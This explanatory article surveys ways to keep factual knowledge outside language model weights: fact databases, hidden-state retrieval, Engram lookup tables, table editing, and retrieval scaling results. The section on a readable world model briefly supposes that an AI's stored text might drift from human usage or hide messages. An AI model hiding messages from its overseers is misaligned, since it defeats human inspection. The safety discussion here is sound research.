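The results against ordinary retrieval were mixed. The researchers compared an LMLM built on the 355-million-parameter GPT-2 design with OpenAI's original GPT-2 of that size, which received four Wikipedia passages with each prompt. The LMLM scored higher on FActScore (23.9 to 20.1) and on questions about obscure entities (52.0 to 37.5). GPT-2 with retrieval scored higher on T-REx (75.8 to 58.7), where the model completes a factual statement. The T-REx statements come word for word from Wikipedia, which makes the right passage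 very easy to find. The original GPT-2 also lacked the LMLM's training on Wikipedia, so the two models differed in more than how they looked things up.

### Deleting a fact

If a fact exists only in the database, deleting the entry should make the model forget it. The TOFU benchmark tests forgetting with 200 invented authors and 20 questions about each. In the version that Zhao and colleagues used, a model trained on all the authors must forget 5% of the material. A statistical test compares it with a model trained without that 5%, and a p-value above 0.05 means the test found no significant difference between them.

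Deleting the relevant entries was enough for the LMLM to pass the test of forgetting, with no further training and no loss on other questions. Negative preference optimization, a strong method that retrains the weights to avoid the unwanted answers, made the model worse at questions about the authors it was supposed to remember.

The test assumes that the database holds every fact to be forgotten, so the researchers had GPT-4o annotate all 4,000 questions and answers. In a real corpus, an annotator may miss a sentence about a person. The model can then learn that sentence in its weights, and deleting the person's database entries would not remove it.

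### Searching with a hidden state

Entries with an entity, a relation and a value work better for birth dates than for most other facts. It is easy to write (Tarnwick, mayor) → Nora Fell, but there is no obvious relation for the fact that Fell won because her opponent had closed the swimming pool. In July 2026, some of the same researchers introduced a more flexible design in *Co-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which lets any short stretch of text serve as a fact and needs no written queries.

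When a Co-LMLM outputs the marker for a fact, the software uses the model's last hidden state at that marker as the query. It searches an index of vectors, each paired with a piece of text from a source document, and inserts the closest vector's text. After "In 2019 the mayor of Tarnwick was", the hidden state can reflect the town, the office and the year, whereas a query made of one entity and one relation would probably leave out the year.

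The model has to learn hidden states that work as queries. For each fact in the training text, an annotator writes a question that the fact answers. The same language model then processes the question. Call its hidden state at the end of the question q, and its hidden state at the fact's marker in the document f. A contrastive loss makes each f similar to its own q and dissimilar to the other questions in the batch. For fact i, it is

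−log [ exp(fᵢ·qᵢ / τ) / Σₖ exp(fᵢ·qₖ / τ) ]

where the sum runs over every question in the batch and fᵢ·qₖ measures similarity on a scale from −1 to 1. The constant τ is 0.07, which magnifies small differences. If the right question scores 0.8 and its only competitor 0.6, the fraction in brackets is already about 95%. The researchers average this loss with its mirror image, which starts from the question and looks for the fact, and add a quarter of the result to the next-token loss. As before, the returned facts don't count in the next-token loss.

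Because of this training, passages that raise the same question get similar hidden states even when their wording differs. To build the index, the researchers ran the trained model over the corpus and saved its hidden state at every fact marker, together with the text of the fact. The Wikipedia index has about 240 million entries, and a larger one that adds educational web pages has 2.2 billion. The models have 135 million and 360 million parameters.

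The 360-million-parameter model, trained on both sources and using the Wikipedia index, correctly answered 21.7% of the 1,000 difficult factual questions in SimpleQA Verified. Feldman and colleagues note that this is in line with GPT-4o mini and above Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the public leaderboard. But those models are older and answered without a datastore, and the benchmark is meant to measure knowledge stored in a model's weights. The researchers' own tests with RAG, which supplied four short passages from Wikipedia, allow a fairer comparison. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for models of the same size trained on the same text.

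| Model | TriviaQA | PopQA | SimpleQA Verified | T-REx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 18.6 | 18.9 | 1.3 | 50.5 |
| Standard with RAG | 42.5 | 33.9 | 15.3 | 86.4 |
| Co-LMLM | 36.9 | 50.6 | 21.7 | 54.5 |
| Co-LMLM with RAG | 48.8 | 51.8 | 27.8 | 86.5 |

RAG alone accounts for most of the improvement on SimpleQA Verified, and it beats Co-LMLM on TriviaQA and T-REx. Co-LMLM does better on PopQA, where the questions used here are about subjects with rarely viewed Wikipedia pages. Using both gives the best results on every test, so there is little reason to treat them as alternatives.

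Using a hidden state as the query also saves time. Forming the query takes about 2 milliseconds, compared with 29 for a variant that writes out a question, and the variant was less accurate on every test. However, people can read only the retrieved text, not the query. When asked who directed *The Photo*, the model retrieved the name of a cinematographer and then began to describe a photographic magazine. A written query might have shown whether the query was wrong or the search had failed. Of 45 errors in a sample of 100 PopQA questions, 32 occurred because the search returned the wrong text, 12 because the model didn't search or searched for the wrong thing, and one because the model failed to use a correct result.

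### The safety argument for a readable world model

Some AI safety researchers have a different reason to move knowledge out of the weights. They want people to be able to see what an AI system believes about the world before it acts. David Manheim argues in *LLMs Don’t Have a Coherent Model of the World* that a language model contains many implicit world models that don't fit together, and that it switches between them according to context without warning. When asked for the kinetic energy of a bludger, a ball in the Harry Potter books, it probably doesn't clearly separate its model of physics from its model of fantasy. Manheim thinks fine-tuning can change which world models dominate but can't override everything the language model learned first.

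Manheim's examples come from GPT-2 and GPT-3.5, which are far weaker than current models. A commenter replied with a simpler explanation for invented facts: training rewards a model more for attempting an answer than for admitting ignorance. Manheim agreed that his account doesn't explain everything. He also doesn't propose an outside store. A store alone wouldn't make a model coherent, because it could list both Owen Hatch and Nora Fell as the current mayor. But people could search it for such contradictions, which they can't do with weights.

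*World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* makes the stronger claim that people who fully understood an AI's world model could align the AI in several ways without also having to decipher its goals and thoughts. It predicts that advanced systems will develop a world model as a separate module, built from concepts that people would recognise. *Research Agenda* proposes building a standalone world model in a symbolic language. Reading that model should be about as hard as understanding a vast codebase while learning new physics from a textbook. The proposal warns that a world model powerful enough to be useful could be dangerous even without an agent attached.

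With current technology, an AI agent could keep its world model in a store of ordinary sentences, equations and program code, and use a language model to plan with it. Only the knowledge inside the language model would then remain hard to inspect. One serious doubt about this design is that the text might grow to terabytes, and its wording might drift from human usage or even hide messages. Another is that every step of a plan would need a full run of the language model, so requiring a more readable store would waste more computation.

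Eric Drexler's proposal gives up some readability for this reason. In *Language for Intelligent Machines* (2021), he argues that machines should record knowledge in a medium more expressive than human language. His later post *QNR prospects are important for AI alignment research* calls these records quasilinguistic neural representations, or QNRs. A QNR is a graph, a set of linked points, in which embeddings serve as words and links serve as grammar. Drexler finds it implausible that training a trillion parameters is the best way to store the 824th digit of pi. He would keep common sense and heavily used skills in the network and put detailed knowledge in a shared store.

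Many AI systems could draw on the same store, so a correction to one entry would reach all of them without retraining. Drexler expects people could translate many entries into ordinary language. In the worst case he considers plausible, they could identify an entry's topic, such as stars rather than molecules, but not its content. Such entries would be much harder to understand than the readable text in an LMLM's database.

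A commenter on Drexler's post objected that forcing knowledge into a simple format may only move whatever doesn't fit to another part of the system. The commenter argued that if a representation people can't understand is useful, training will produce it wherever the designer left the system unconstrained. Drexler answered that a system's design affects where knowledge ends up, and that agents can have enough capacity for their own tasks with little to spare.

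### What remains in the weights

Feldman and colleagues ran a small test relevant to this objection. They prevented their models from searching, so any remaining knowledge had to come from the weights. In the 360-million-parameter model trained on web pages and Wikipedia, accuracy fell from 36.9% to 9.2% on TriviaQA and from 54.5% to 33.3% on T-REx. The standard model scored 18.6% and 50.5%, so training had kept much of the knowledge out of the weights, but far from all of it.

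On PopQA, the model without its index scored 17.3%, close to the standard model's 18.9%. Small models know little about such obscure subjects, so there was little knowledge to remove. On FActScore, it scored 16.2 and the standard model 11.9, possibly because the test measures the share of claims that are true, so a model can score higher by making safer claims.

Facts that remain in the weights can weaken developers' control over what the model says, because Co-LMLM answers from its weights when it finds no sufficiently similar entry. If developers deleted an entry, the model might still produce the fact. Zhao and colleagues' original design returns "unknown" instead, which shows that the entry is missing. However, they had not trained the model to handle that reply, and it continues writing after the word.

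### Deciding in advance what counts as a fact

Both designs depend on an annotator that marks, before training starts, which pieces of text count as facts. The choice is partly arbitrary. The original LMLM pipeline found 54.6 million facts in its Wikipedia collection, an improved version found about 145 million, and Co-LMLM's annotator found about 240 million. Part of the difference arises because the first pipeline cut long articles short, but the other two processed whole articles, so truncation doesn't explain the gap between them.

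Annotators also make mistakes. In 25 Wikipedia articles, Co-LMLM's annotator missed 19 of 723 facts. But 11% of its 790 annotations did not mark a real, new fact, and only 76% were right in every respect. The annotator was trained on examples from Gemini 3.1 Pro, a larger model, which made 620 annotations on the same text. A false annotation teaches the model to search where there is nothing to find. If a question reveals its own answer or a later fact, the model can learn that fact in its weights.

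Zhao and colleagues partly answer the objection. They ranked facts by how much a lookup helped the model predict them, then trained models with different shares of the facts moved to the database, from none to all. Perplexity and factual accuracy kept improving as the share rose. So for facts that fit the format, a developer who is unsure which ones to mark for lookup can mark too many rather than too few. The experiment doesn't cover knowledge that doesn't fit, such as how a town council works or why a war began. Co-LMLM accepts free text, but its annotator still looks for the shortest phrase that answers a question.

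### Small models

The largest model either group trained from scratch has 382 million parameters, well short of even Karpathy's billion, and both groups acknowledge this limit. Better results at this size don't guarantee better results in a large model, because small models have the most to gain from a database. The largest models Calderon and colleagues tested had already stored nearly all the Wikipedia facts in the test, so a database of such facts would mainly help those models recall what they already store.

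For a large model, the stronger reasons to keep facts outside the weights may be that people can delete them, correct them and trace them to a source. Those benefits require that the model not memorise the facts as well, and a large model has much more room than a small one to memorise whatever the annotator misses.

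## The case for a separate trained memory inside the model

Recalling a fixed fact and reasoning about a new problem are different jobs, but a standard language model does both with the same layers. Some researchers want to give the model a large table for recall and layers of computation for reasoning, and to train both in a single run. The model would keep its facts in its weights, so it wouldn't need to search for them, and recalling them would take very little computation. Ordinary next-token training would determine what the table stores, so no annotator would have to decide beforehand what counts as a fact.

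*Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, January 2026) made this case when it introduced Engram, a design from DeepSeek and Peking University that adds a lookup table to the model. The paper calls the table conditional memory because the model reads only a few of its rows for each token. It cites an experiment in which other researchers translated a model's hidden state into words, layer by layer, at the end of the phrase "Diana, Princess of Wales". In the first two layers, the hidden state represented a country in the United Kingdom. At layer 5 it represented the title given to the wife of the Prince of Wales, and only at layer 6 did it represent Diana herself. The model took six layers to work out whom the phrase refers to, but the answer is the same every time, so a table could supply it in one step.

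### How Engram looks up a phrase

Engram stores vectors for n-grams, which are sequences of n tokens. *Qwen4’s 35B is really about 55B* (Kellogg, 2026) explains n-gram lookup with the phrase "New York City". When the model reaches "City", the software looks up the two-token and three-token sequences that end there, "York City" and "New York City". Engram ignores differences such as capital letters, so "new york city" retrieves the same vectors.

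A table with a row for every possible sequence would be far too large. Even after DeepSeek merges such variants, its current vocabulary has about 99,000 tokens, which makes 9.8 billion possible pairs. Engram therefore uses a hash function, a fixed formula that turns any sequence into a row number. Different sequences sometimes get the same row, so Engram hashes each sequence in eight ways, each with its own table. Two sequences that share a row in one table are unlikely to share one in all eight. The model looks up eight rows for "York City" and eight for "New York City", then joins all 16 end to end into one long vector, e.

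The row numbers depend only on the tokens, so e is the same whether the text is about the city's budget or about New York City FC, a football club. The model therefore needs a way to reduce the effect of a vector that doesn't suit the context. Two trained matrices turn e into a key, k = W_K e, and a value, v = W_V e. The model compares the key with its hidden state h, which already contains information from earlier in the text because attention has run at least once. The result is a gate α between 0 and 1:

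α = σ( N(h)·N(k) / √d )

Here N rescales a vector to a standard length, d is the number of entries in the hidden state, and σ maps any number to one between 0 and 1. The model multiplies the value by the gate, mixes in nearby tokens in a small step, and adds the result to the hidden state.

If we ignore some trained scaling factors, N gives both vectors a length of √d, so the expression in brackets equals √d times the cosine of the angle between them. The main Engram model has d = 2,560, so √d is about 50.6. If the key for "New York City" points only slightly in the direction of the hidden state, with a cosine of 0.05, the expression is 2.53 and the gate is 0.93, which lets most of the stored vector through. With a cosine of −0.05, the gate is 0.07, which blocks nearly all of it.

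Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Gate Decide*, measured the gates in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a released model with tables of this kind. When the model read "Who is the author of *The Pianoplayers*?", one of its gates was 0.035 at "The" and between 0.20 and 0.26 at the three tokens of "Pianoplayers". The gates also depended on context. The combined strength of the gates for "a good" was 57 times as high in "key to a good holiday" as in "there is a good and clear reason".

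The rows with large gates tend to belong to rare names. Before the researchers compressed the tables to about one bit per number, the model correctly named Anthony Burgess as the author of *The Pianoplayers*. Afterward, it named Ellen Gilchrist. Accuracy on PopQA fell by 6.2 points for the least popular quarter of subjects and by 1.5 points for the most popular quarter. The tables thus seem to matter most for rare facts, which are the hardest to store through ordinary training.

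### How much of a model should be a table

Most large models use less than half of their weights for any given token. In a mixture-of-experts model, each feed-forward layer consists of many small networks called experts, and a router picks a few for each token. The unused experts add capacity without adding computation. A lookup table has the same advantage, so a designer with a fixed number of spare parameters has to divide them between experts and table rows.

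Cheng and colleagues trained two series of models to find the best division of spare parameters between the experts and the table. Within each series, they moved spare parameters from the experts to the table while holding the total number of parameters and the computation per token constant. Each model in the larger series had about 9.9 billion parameters, of which 993 million were active for each token.

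The loss on held-out text followed a U-shaped curve as the table's share of the spare parameters increased. In the larger series, the loss was 1.7248 with experts alone and 1.7109 with about 20% of the spare parameters in the table, and it rose again as the table's share grew further. The best share was 20 to 25% in both series. A model with about 60% in the table still did roughly as well as one with experts alone. If the losses use natural logarithms, as is usual, the best division lowered perplexity from 5.61 to 5.53, a drop of only 1.4%, but it required no extra parameters or computation.

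The U shape is evidence that experts and tables serve different functions. If a table were only a better or worse kind of expert, the best design would use only one of them. The result also counts against the more extreme hopes for a tiny cognitive core, since a model of fixed total size did best with at least three-quarters of its spare parameters in experts.

However, table parameters are easier than experts to store outside the graphics chip's memory. A router chooses experts from the hidden state, so it can't choose them until the model has computed that state. The row numbers depend only on the tokens, so software can start fetching the rows from a computer's ordinary memory while the graphics chip works on the first layer. When Cheng and colleagues attached a table of 100 billion parameters to a model with 8 billion and kept the table in ordinary memory, output slowed by 2.8%. A developer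 can therefore enlarge the table without removing any experts. In a second experiment, the loss fell steadily as the researchers expanded the table to about 13 billion parameters while keeping the model at 3 billion.

### Gains in reasoning

In a larger test, Cheng and colleagues trained two models, each with 26.7 billion parameters, on the same 262 billion tokens. One had 72 routed experts in each layer, and the other had 55 and a memory table of 5.7 billion parameters. A third model kept the 55 experts and had a memory table of 18.5 billion parameters. All three used 3.8 billion parameters per token. The table below gives some of their scores, in percent.

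| Test | Experts only | 5.7-billion table | 18.5-billion table |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA (obscure facts) | 19.2 | 19.4 | 21.2 |
| TriviaQA (general facts) | 48.8 | 50.7 | 51.8 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 57.4 | 60.4 | 60.6 |
| BBH (difficult reasoning tasks) | 50.9 | 55.9 | 57.5 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 70.1 | 73.8 | 76.4 |
| WinoGrande (resolving pronouns) | 67.6 | 67.8 | 68.1 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 37.8 | 40.8 | 38.4 |
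| MATH (competition problems) | 28.3 | 30.7 | 30.6 |

Cheng and colleagues emphasise that reasoning improved more than knowledge, which is surprising for a component meant to store facts. Scores rose by 5.0 points on BBH, a reasoning benchmark, and by 3.0 on MMLU, a knowledge benchmark. (The 3.4 given for MMLU in their abstract is the gain on MMLU-Redux, a corrected version.) The full results don't consistently follow this pattern. Scores on a set of Chinese exams rose by 4.7 points, while those on WinoGrande, which tests common-sense reasoning, hardly changed.

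The table improved accuracy on plain factual questions only slightly. The model stored many of its facts there, since switching the table off removed most of its accuracy on these questions, but it stored few facts that the model without a table lacked. Allen-Zhu and Li's estimate of 2 bits of knowledge per parameter would predict this, because the two models had the same number of parameters. Accuracy on PopQA rose more clearly when the larger table added 12.8 billion parameters.

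Cheng and colleagues argue that the table improves reasoning, even though it stores facts, because the early layers no longer have to assemble phrases such as "Diana, Princess of Wales", which leaves more layers for everything else. When they compared hidden states in the two models of equal size, those at layer 5 of the model with the table most resembled those at about layer 12 of the model without one.

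The Engram researchers also argue that attention no longer has to piece together neighbouring words, which leaves it free to connect distant parts of a text. In one test, the models had to find several facts hidden in a text of about 32,000 tokens. The Engram model scored 97.0 and the comparison model 84.2, even though the researchers had stopped the Engram model's pretraining early so that both started from the same loss.

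Work at Alibaba casts some doubt on the first explanation and suggests that some of the benefit probably has another cause. If a table helps mainly by sparing the early layers, it should help much less deep in the network. Cheng and colleagues did find the second layer best in a 12-layer model. But *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) reports tests of tables at depths from layer 1 to layer 25, in which no depth was consistently better and the deep placements remained competitive. Alibaba's designers chose layer 2 because it gives the software time to fetch the rows during layer 1.

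### Lookup tables in released models

DeepSeek and Alibaba both released models with lookup tables in the second half of 2026. DeepSeek's own report, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), gives the model 552 billion parameters in its layers and another 196 billion in Engram tables, close to the share that did best in the small experiments. The tables serve two of the model's 40 layers. In each of the two, the model looks up sequences of two, three and four tokens, using eight hash functions for each length. Each function has a table of about 16 million rows, with 256 numbers in a row:

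2 layers × 3 lengths × 8 tables × 16 million rows × 256 numbers ≈ 196 billion

For each token, the model reads 48 of these rows, or about 12 kilobytes out of 203 gigabytes. DeepSeek reports that the base version matches an earlier model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base, in knowledge, reasoning and coding with a third of the parameters. The comparison doesn't show how much the tables contributed, because DeepSeek also changed the attention layers and the training data.

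The tables also take up a lot of memory. Chen and colleagues found that on a machine with eight graphics chips, storing the tables on the chips left one-ninth as much room for the saved attention data of ongoing conversations as moving them to ordinary memory. The tables took up 203 gigabytes of ordinary memory when stored there.

Alibaba first put a table in Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. On December 4, 2026, it released the weights of a smaller model, Qwen4-35B-A3B, which TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026) describes as designed to run on people's own machines. The "35B" in the name excludes the table. Qwen, Alibaba's model team, lists 57 billion parameters on the page where it publishes the weights. Kellogg divides these into 35 billion in the main model, 20.5 billion in the table and 2 billion in a part that drafts several tokens at once.

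Qwen4 reads 16 rows of 128 numbers from a table for each token. According to *Qwen4 35B-A3B*, a guide from Unsloth, a company that makes compressed versions of open models, the table comes as a separate file that can stay on a solid-state drive. The software then reads only the rows it needs, and a 3-bit version of the model runs in about 18 gigabytes of memory.

Kellogg sees the design as the way to build Karpathy's cognitive core, with a small model that reasons and obscure knowledge kept in cheap storage. Qwen4 fits that description better than DeepSeek's model, whose layers are still very large. Both companies trained the table and the layers together from the start, but developers can also add a table to a finished model, as *Augmenting Pretrained Language Models with N-gram Embeddings through Incremental Training* (2026) does.

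### Changing a fact in the table

Correcting a fact by changing a few rows of the table is difficult, because the table stores vectors for sequences of tokens and has no entry for the fact itself. Suppose a model still names Owen Hatch as mayor of Tarnwick, and that "Tarnwick" is a single token. In "the mayor of Tarnwick is", the model reads the rows for "of Tarnwick" and "mayor of Tarnwick" when it reaches the town's name. A developer can change those rows until the model answers "Nora Fell". But the question "Who governs Tarnwick?" uses different rows, so the model may still answer "Owen Hatch". The sequence "of Tarnwick" also occurs in "the population of Tarnwick", so the change may affect that answer as well. If the developer corrects several facts at once, two corrections may require opposite changes to the same row.

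Cai, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *EngramEdit*, developed a method that deals with these problems in three steps:

1. The language model writes several rewordings of the request, so that the correction covers more of the rows that a future question might use.
2. With all weights fixed, the software searches for one vector that makes the model give the new answer. It adds this vector to the table's output at the end of the subject's name and averages the error over all the wordings.
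3. The software then distributes the required change among the rows.

The third step is a least-squares problem. Let A be a grid with a line for each wording and a column for each n-gram, containing a 1 where the wording uses the n-gram and a 0 elsewhere. B holds the change that each wording needs, and U the unknown changes to the rows, with uⱼ for n-gram j. The software minimises

‖AU − B‖² + Σⱼ λⱼ‖uⱼ‖²

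The first term is small if the row changes add up to the change each wording requires. The second penalizes large changes, and λⱼ is higher for short or common n-grams because unrelated texts are more likely to use them. Suppose there is one wording and two n-grams, with λⱼ set to 1 for "of Tarnwick" and 0.1 for "mayor of Tarnwick". The solution puts about 8% of the required change into "of Tarnwick" and 83% into "mayor of Tarnwick", and leaves about 8% undone. Most of the change therefore affects a sequence that people rarely use except to discuss the mayor.

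Cai and colleagues tested the method on two standard sets of edits, CounterFact and ZsRE. The table gives success rates, in percent, on the edited questions, on rewordings of them and on unrelated facts.

| | CounterFact: edited | New wordings | Unrelated | ZsRE: edited | New wordings | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 9.5 | 11.2 | 86.8 | 36.9 | 36.5 | 41.6 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 94.9 | 63.6 | 43.8 | 76.7 | 76.8 | 43.1 |
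| Fine-tuning the subject's rows | 99.0 | 59.1 | 85.2 | 66.9 | 56.5 | 36.9 |
| EngramEdit | 99.5 | 97.0 | 85.2 | 97.3 | 93.7 | 38.3 |

On CounterFact, ordinary fine-tuning halved the model's accuracy on unrelated facts, while EngramEdit lowered it by less than two points. Plain fine-tuning of only the subject's rows protected unrelated facts just as well, so the protection seems to come mostly from leaving the other weights unchanged. EngramEdit improved on row-only fine-tuning by raising success on new wordings from 59.1% to 97.0%.

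The results for unrelated facts on ZsRE were worse. EngramEdit lowered accuracy from 41.6% to 38.3%, and the two other methods that changed only the table lowered it further. All five methods that changed the model elsewhere raised it, possibly because training on some of the questions also taught the model how to answer others in the expected form.

A corrected fact is more useful if the model can also reason with it. Cai and colleagues tested for this ability with questions that need the new fact as one step in a chain of reasoning. When the model wrote out its reasoning, EngramEdit's accuracy was nearly three times that of the next-best method.

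### Updating the table again and again

Correcting single facts is easier than teaching a model new material month after month. In *Representation Drift in Continual Learning*, Wu (2026) trained Qwen3.8-Flash-Next on seven tasks in a row and compared three ways of storing what it learned. The first changed only the table. The other two used LoRA, a common method that trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the original ones fixed. The second method used a single LoRA for all seven tasks, and the third used a new LoRA for each task, which Wu merged into the model afterwards.

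Wu then measured how much the model's internal representations changed on ordinary mathematics and code, which it was not being trained on. Table updates changed them by 26% on mathematics and 15% on code, compared with 64% and 35% for merged LoRAs and 97% and 39% for the single LoRA. The change from table updates reached 25% after the first task and then stopped growing, whereas with LoRA it kept accumulating. But the model learned the new tasks less well with table updates. Later tasks interfered with earlier ones inside the table, and the model lost as much of the old material as it did with the single LoRA.

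A follow-up, Wu (2026), in *Delta N-gram*, makes table updates reversible. The original table stays as it is, and a separate patch holds any changes, so the model reads the sum of the two. A small network with 4.1 million parameters reads new text and outputs, for each row that the text uses, a target t and a strength β between 0 and 1. If only one token in a block of text uses a row, the patch for that row changes as follows:

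new patch = (1 − β) × old patch + β × t

This method doesn't need the error calculations used in ordinary training, and deleting the patch restores the original model exactly. In a version built on a 0.6-billion-parameter model, all 16 test facts remained after a second round of writing, compared with two to four when ordinary training updated the table. However, when Wu reworded the questions, the model did no better than with an empty patch.

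The results on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next were also mixed. Wu stored news articles in the patch and measured how well the model predicted further text about the same events. The model's loss fell by 0.068 per token, but a patch made from a different article provided almost two-thirds of that improvement, so much of the gain had little to do with the facts in the right article. On the seven tasks, the patch stayed stable through 35,000 writes and the model forgot very little afterwards. However, it had learned little in the first place, recalling only about a quarter of the examples it had stored, and its number of correct answers on 448 test questions fell by 12.

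Table updates currently suit a list of specific corrections better than a stream of new documents. EngramEdit receives each fact already split into a subject, a relation and a new value, and it tests many wordings before it changes anything. A news article doesn't come with its facts split up this way or with alternative wordings to test.

### Larger units of memory

Other designs store knowledge in larger pieces than an n-gram. In 2025, researchers at Apple trained small language models with what they call hierarchical memories. The model receives a block of extra weights chosen to suit the topic of the text, rather than rows chosen by the last few tokens. A model with 160 million parameters that fetched 18 million more from a bank of 4.6 billion performed about as well as an ordinary model more than twice its size. A block chosen by topic can help even when the text doesn't contain the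 exact name that an n-gram table would need.

Parametric RAG (P-RAG) trains separate weights for each document, which makes it closer to retrieval than Engram is, because every piece of memory comes from one known text. A developer can withdraw a document by deleting its weights, and users can still read the original. However, each document requires its own training run, and its weights may take up far more space than the text.

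### A table that people cannot read

An n-gram table doesn't record which document a fact came from. Its rows are lists of numbers learned from all the training text. Someone checking what the table holds about Tarnwick can find the rows for "of Tarnwick" and measure how far the gate opens, but can't read the name "Nora Fell" in them. An LMLM's database, by contrast, stores the mayor's name in plain text.

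Deleting a fact is also less certain. Each of DeepSeek's tables for pairs of tokens has 16 million rows for 9.8 billion possible pairs, so about 600 pairs share each row. Most of those pairs never occur in real text, but a developer who clears a row can't be sure what else depended on it. The fact may also be stored in the rows for other phrases or in the model's layers.

Changes to a table are easier to trace than changes to ordinary weights. Wu traced most of the unwanted changes in the model's representations to eight rows for formatting sequences that appeared in every training example. Setting the patch to zero in those rows removed over 98% of the change in the second layer's representations of mathematical text, but it also removed the patch's improvement in predicting such text.

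Kellogg suggests that companies could treat corrections like database updates. Each change in policy would get a small patch with a version number, tested on questions the patch was not trained on. A faulty patch could then be withdrawn. Developers could not read a patch, so they would still have to judge it by the model's answers. Kellogg also wonders whether the thousandth patch would be as easy to release as the first.

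## Which route answers factual questions better, and at what cost

A developer with a collection of text can train a model on it, put it in a datastore for retrieval, or divide it between the two. These choices are hard to compare using a finished model, because outsiders rarely know what text it was trained on. For *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026) therefore trained models from scratch, with 30 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 100 billion tokens of web text.

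The researchers then gave each model datastores of different sizes, up to 20 billion tokens. In the main experiment, the datastores came from the same collection of web pages as the training data but held only text the model had not read. For each question, a vector search added the five best-matching passages to the prompt.

### A scaling law for training and retrieval

Singh and colleagues measured how well each model predicted the correct answers on nine sets of questions. They then fitted this formula to each set:

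L(N, D, R) = P(N, D) − C · (N/10⁹)^−δ · ((D/N)/10)^−ζ · ln(1 + ηR/10⁹)

P(N, D) is the loss without retrieval, and everything after the minus sign is the amount by which retrieval lowers it. The loss without retrieval has a formula of its own:

P(N, D) = A · (N/10⁹)^−α + B · (D/10⁹)^−β + L₀

The symbols have these meanings:

- L is the model's loss on the correct answer. Lower is better.
- N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, and R the number of tokens in the datastore.
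- A and α describe how the loss falls as the model grows, and B and β how it falls with more training text. L₀ is the loss that would remain however large both became.
- C sets the overall size of the gain from retrieval.
- δ describes how the gain depends on the size of the model. If it is positive, smaller models gain more.
- ζ describes how the gain depends on the number of training tokens per parameter. If it is positive, models with less training gain more.
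- η sets the datastore size at which retrieval starts to help.

For a model with 1 billion parameters and 10 training tokens per parameter, the factors with δ and ζ both equal 1. On Natural Questions, a set of questions that people typed into Google, the fit gives C = 0.01321 and η = 10⁶. The gain from retrieval is then:

- With 1 billion tokens in the datastore, 0.01321 × ln(1 + 10⁶) ≈ 0.18.
- With 10 billion tokens, 0.01321 × ln(1 + 10⁷) ≈ 0.21.

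Ten times as much text therefore adds only 0.03. The other two exponents, which are δ = 0.604 and ζ = 0.258 on Natural Questions, matter more. With the smaller datastore, the gain falls to 0.09 for a model with 3 billion parameters and the same training ratio, and to 0.10 for the original model after ten times as much training. Singh and colleagues describe L as both a log loss and a perplexity, so these figures are better for comparing models than for calculating how much more probable the right answer became.

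The fitted value of η doesn't show how large a datastore must be before retrieval starts to help, because the fitting procedure capped η at 10⁶ and the fit reached that cap on every benchmark. Taken literally, the formula implies that a datastore of 1 million tokens gives half the gain of one with 1 billion, but the researchers have no measurements to support this.

In these measurements, the gain levels off early as the datastore grows. A datastore with one token per model parameter gave a median of 91% of the largest gain, and datastores up to 20 times that size added little. But a small datastore may not be enough for rare facts, because a random sample of 1 billion tokens from the web will omit most of them. Some of the gain therefore probably comes from passages that are on the right topic but don't contain the answer.

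Singh and colleagues calculated how many training tokens each datastore token could replace. They worked out how much more training text a model would have needed to match its retrieval loss without retrieval, then divided those extra tokens by the number of tokens in the datastore. On Natural Questions, one datastore token replaced 0.23 training tokens for models trained on one token per parameter, 2.7 for models trained on 10, and 13.6 for models trained on 100. Across all the benchmarks, retrieval began to replace training efficiently at about 5 training tokens per parameter (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 6.4).

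Retrieval lowers loss by less in well-trained models than in less-trained ones, but it replaces more training in them because they gain even less from further training. A small improvement from retrieval can therefore take a great deal of extra training text to match.

A lower loss doesn't always mean more correct answers. Suppose a retrieved passage raises the probability of the right answer from 1% to 10% and that of a wrong one from 20% to 40%. The loss on the right answer falls a lot, but the model still gives the wrong one. On five of six multiple-choice benchmarks, loss improved more for smaller models, while accuracy improved more for larger ones. The accuracy result comes only from multiple-choice tests, because the share of exact answers hardly varied on Natural Questions and SimpleQA, where models must write out the answer.

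### Looking up text the model has already read

Retrieval can help even when the datastore contains nothing new. Singh and colleagues repeated the experiment with datastores made from each model's own training text. For models with 728 million parameters or more, these datastores produced 72 to 92% of the gain from unseen text. Most of the benefit for these models therefore came from retrieving information that was in their training text but that they couldn't use unaided. The extra gain from unseen text was largest for models with little training.

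Fang, Voice and colleagues (2025), in *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time is a Compute Multiplier*, had already found the same effect in larger models. They trained five models on about 20 tokens per parameter, then let each one search the datasets used in its training. They fitted a curve to the models' accuracy on the MMLU exam questions against training computation, and used it to estimate how much more computation each model would have needed to do as well without retrieval.

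| Parameters | MMLU alone (%) | MMLU with retrieval (%) | Computation needed to match retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.4 billion | 48.7 | 60.6 | 5.3 times |
| 12.6 billion | 60.2 | 69.4 | 7.2 times |
| 23.3 billion | 66.2 | 74.1 | 4.7 times |
| 36.8 billion | 71.1 | 77.8 | 4.2 times |
| 77.8 billion | 76.3 | 81.9 | 2.9 times |

The datasets contained more text than the smaller models' training data, but searching only as much text as each model was trained on gave similar results on MMLU. Removing documents that overlapped with the test questions also made little difference.

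The gain in accuracy shrinks from 11.9 points in the smallest model to 5.5 in the largest, whereas Singh and colleagues found larger gains in larger models. Both patterns could hold, because the two studies cover different ranges of model size. Very small models may be unable to use a passage well, while large ones have fewer wrong answers to correct. The studies also used different questions and search systems, which could explain the discrepancy instead.

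Retrieval improves accuracy far more on obscure facts than on exam questions. Fang and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B on SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions. The model answered 1.5% correctly alone, 65.7% with retrieval, and 74.0% when a second model re-sorted the search results. The same system raised its score on MMLU, a set of exam questions, only from 71.6% to 77.7%.

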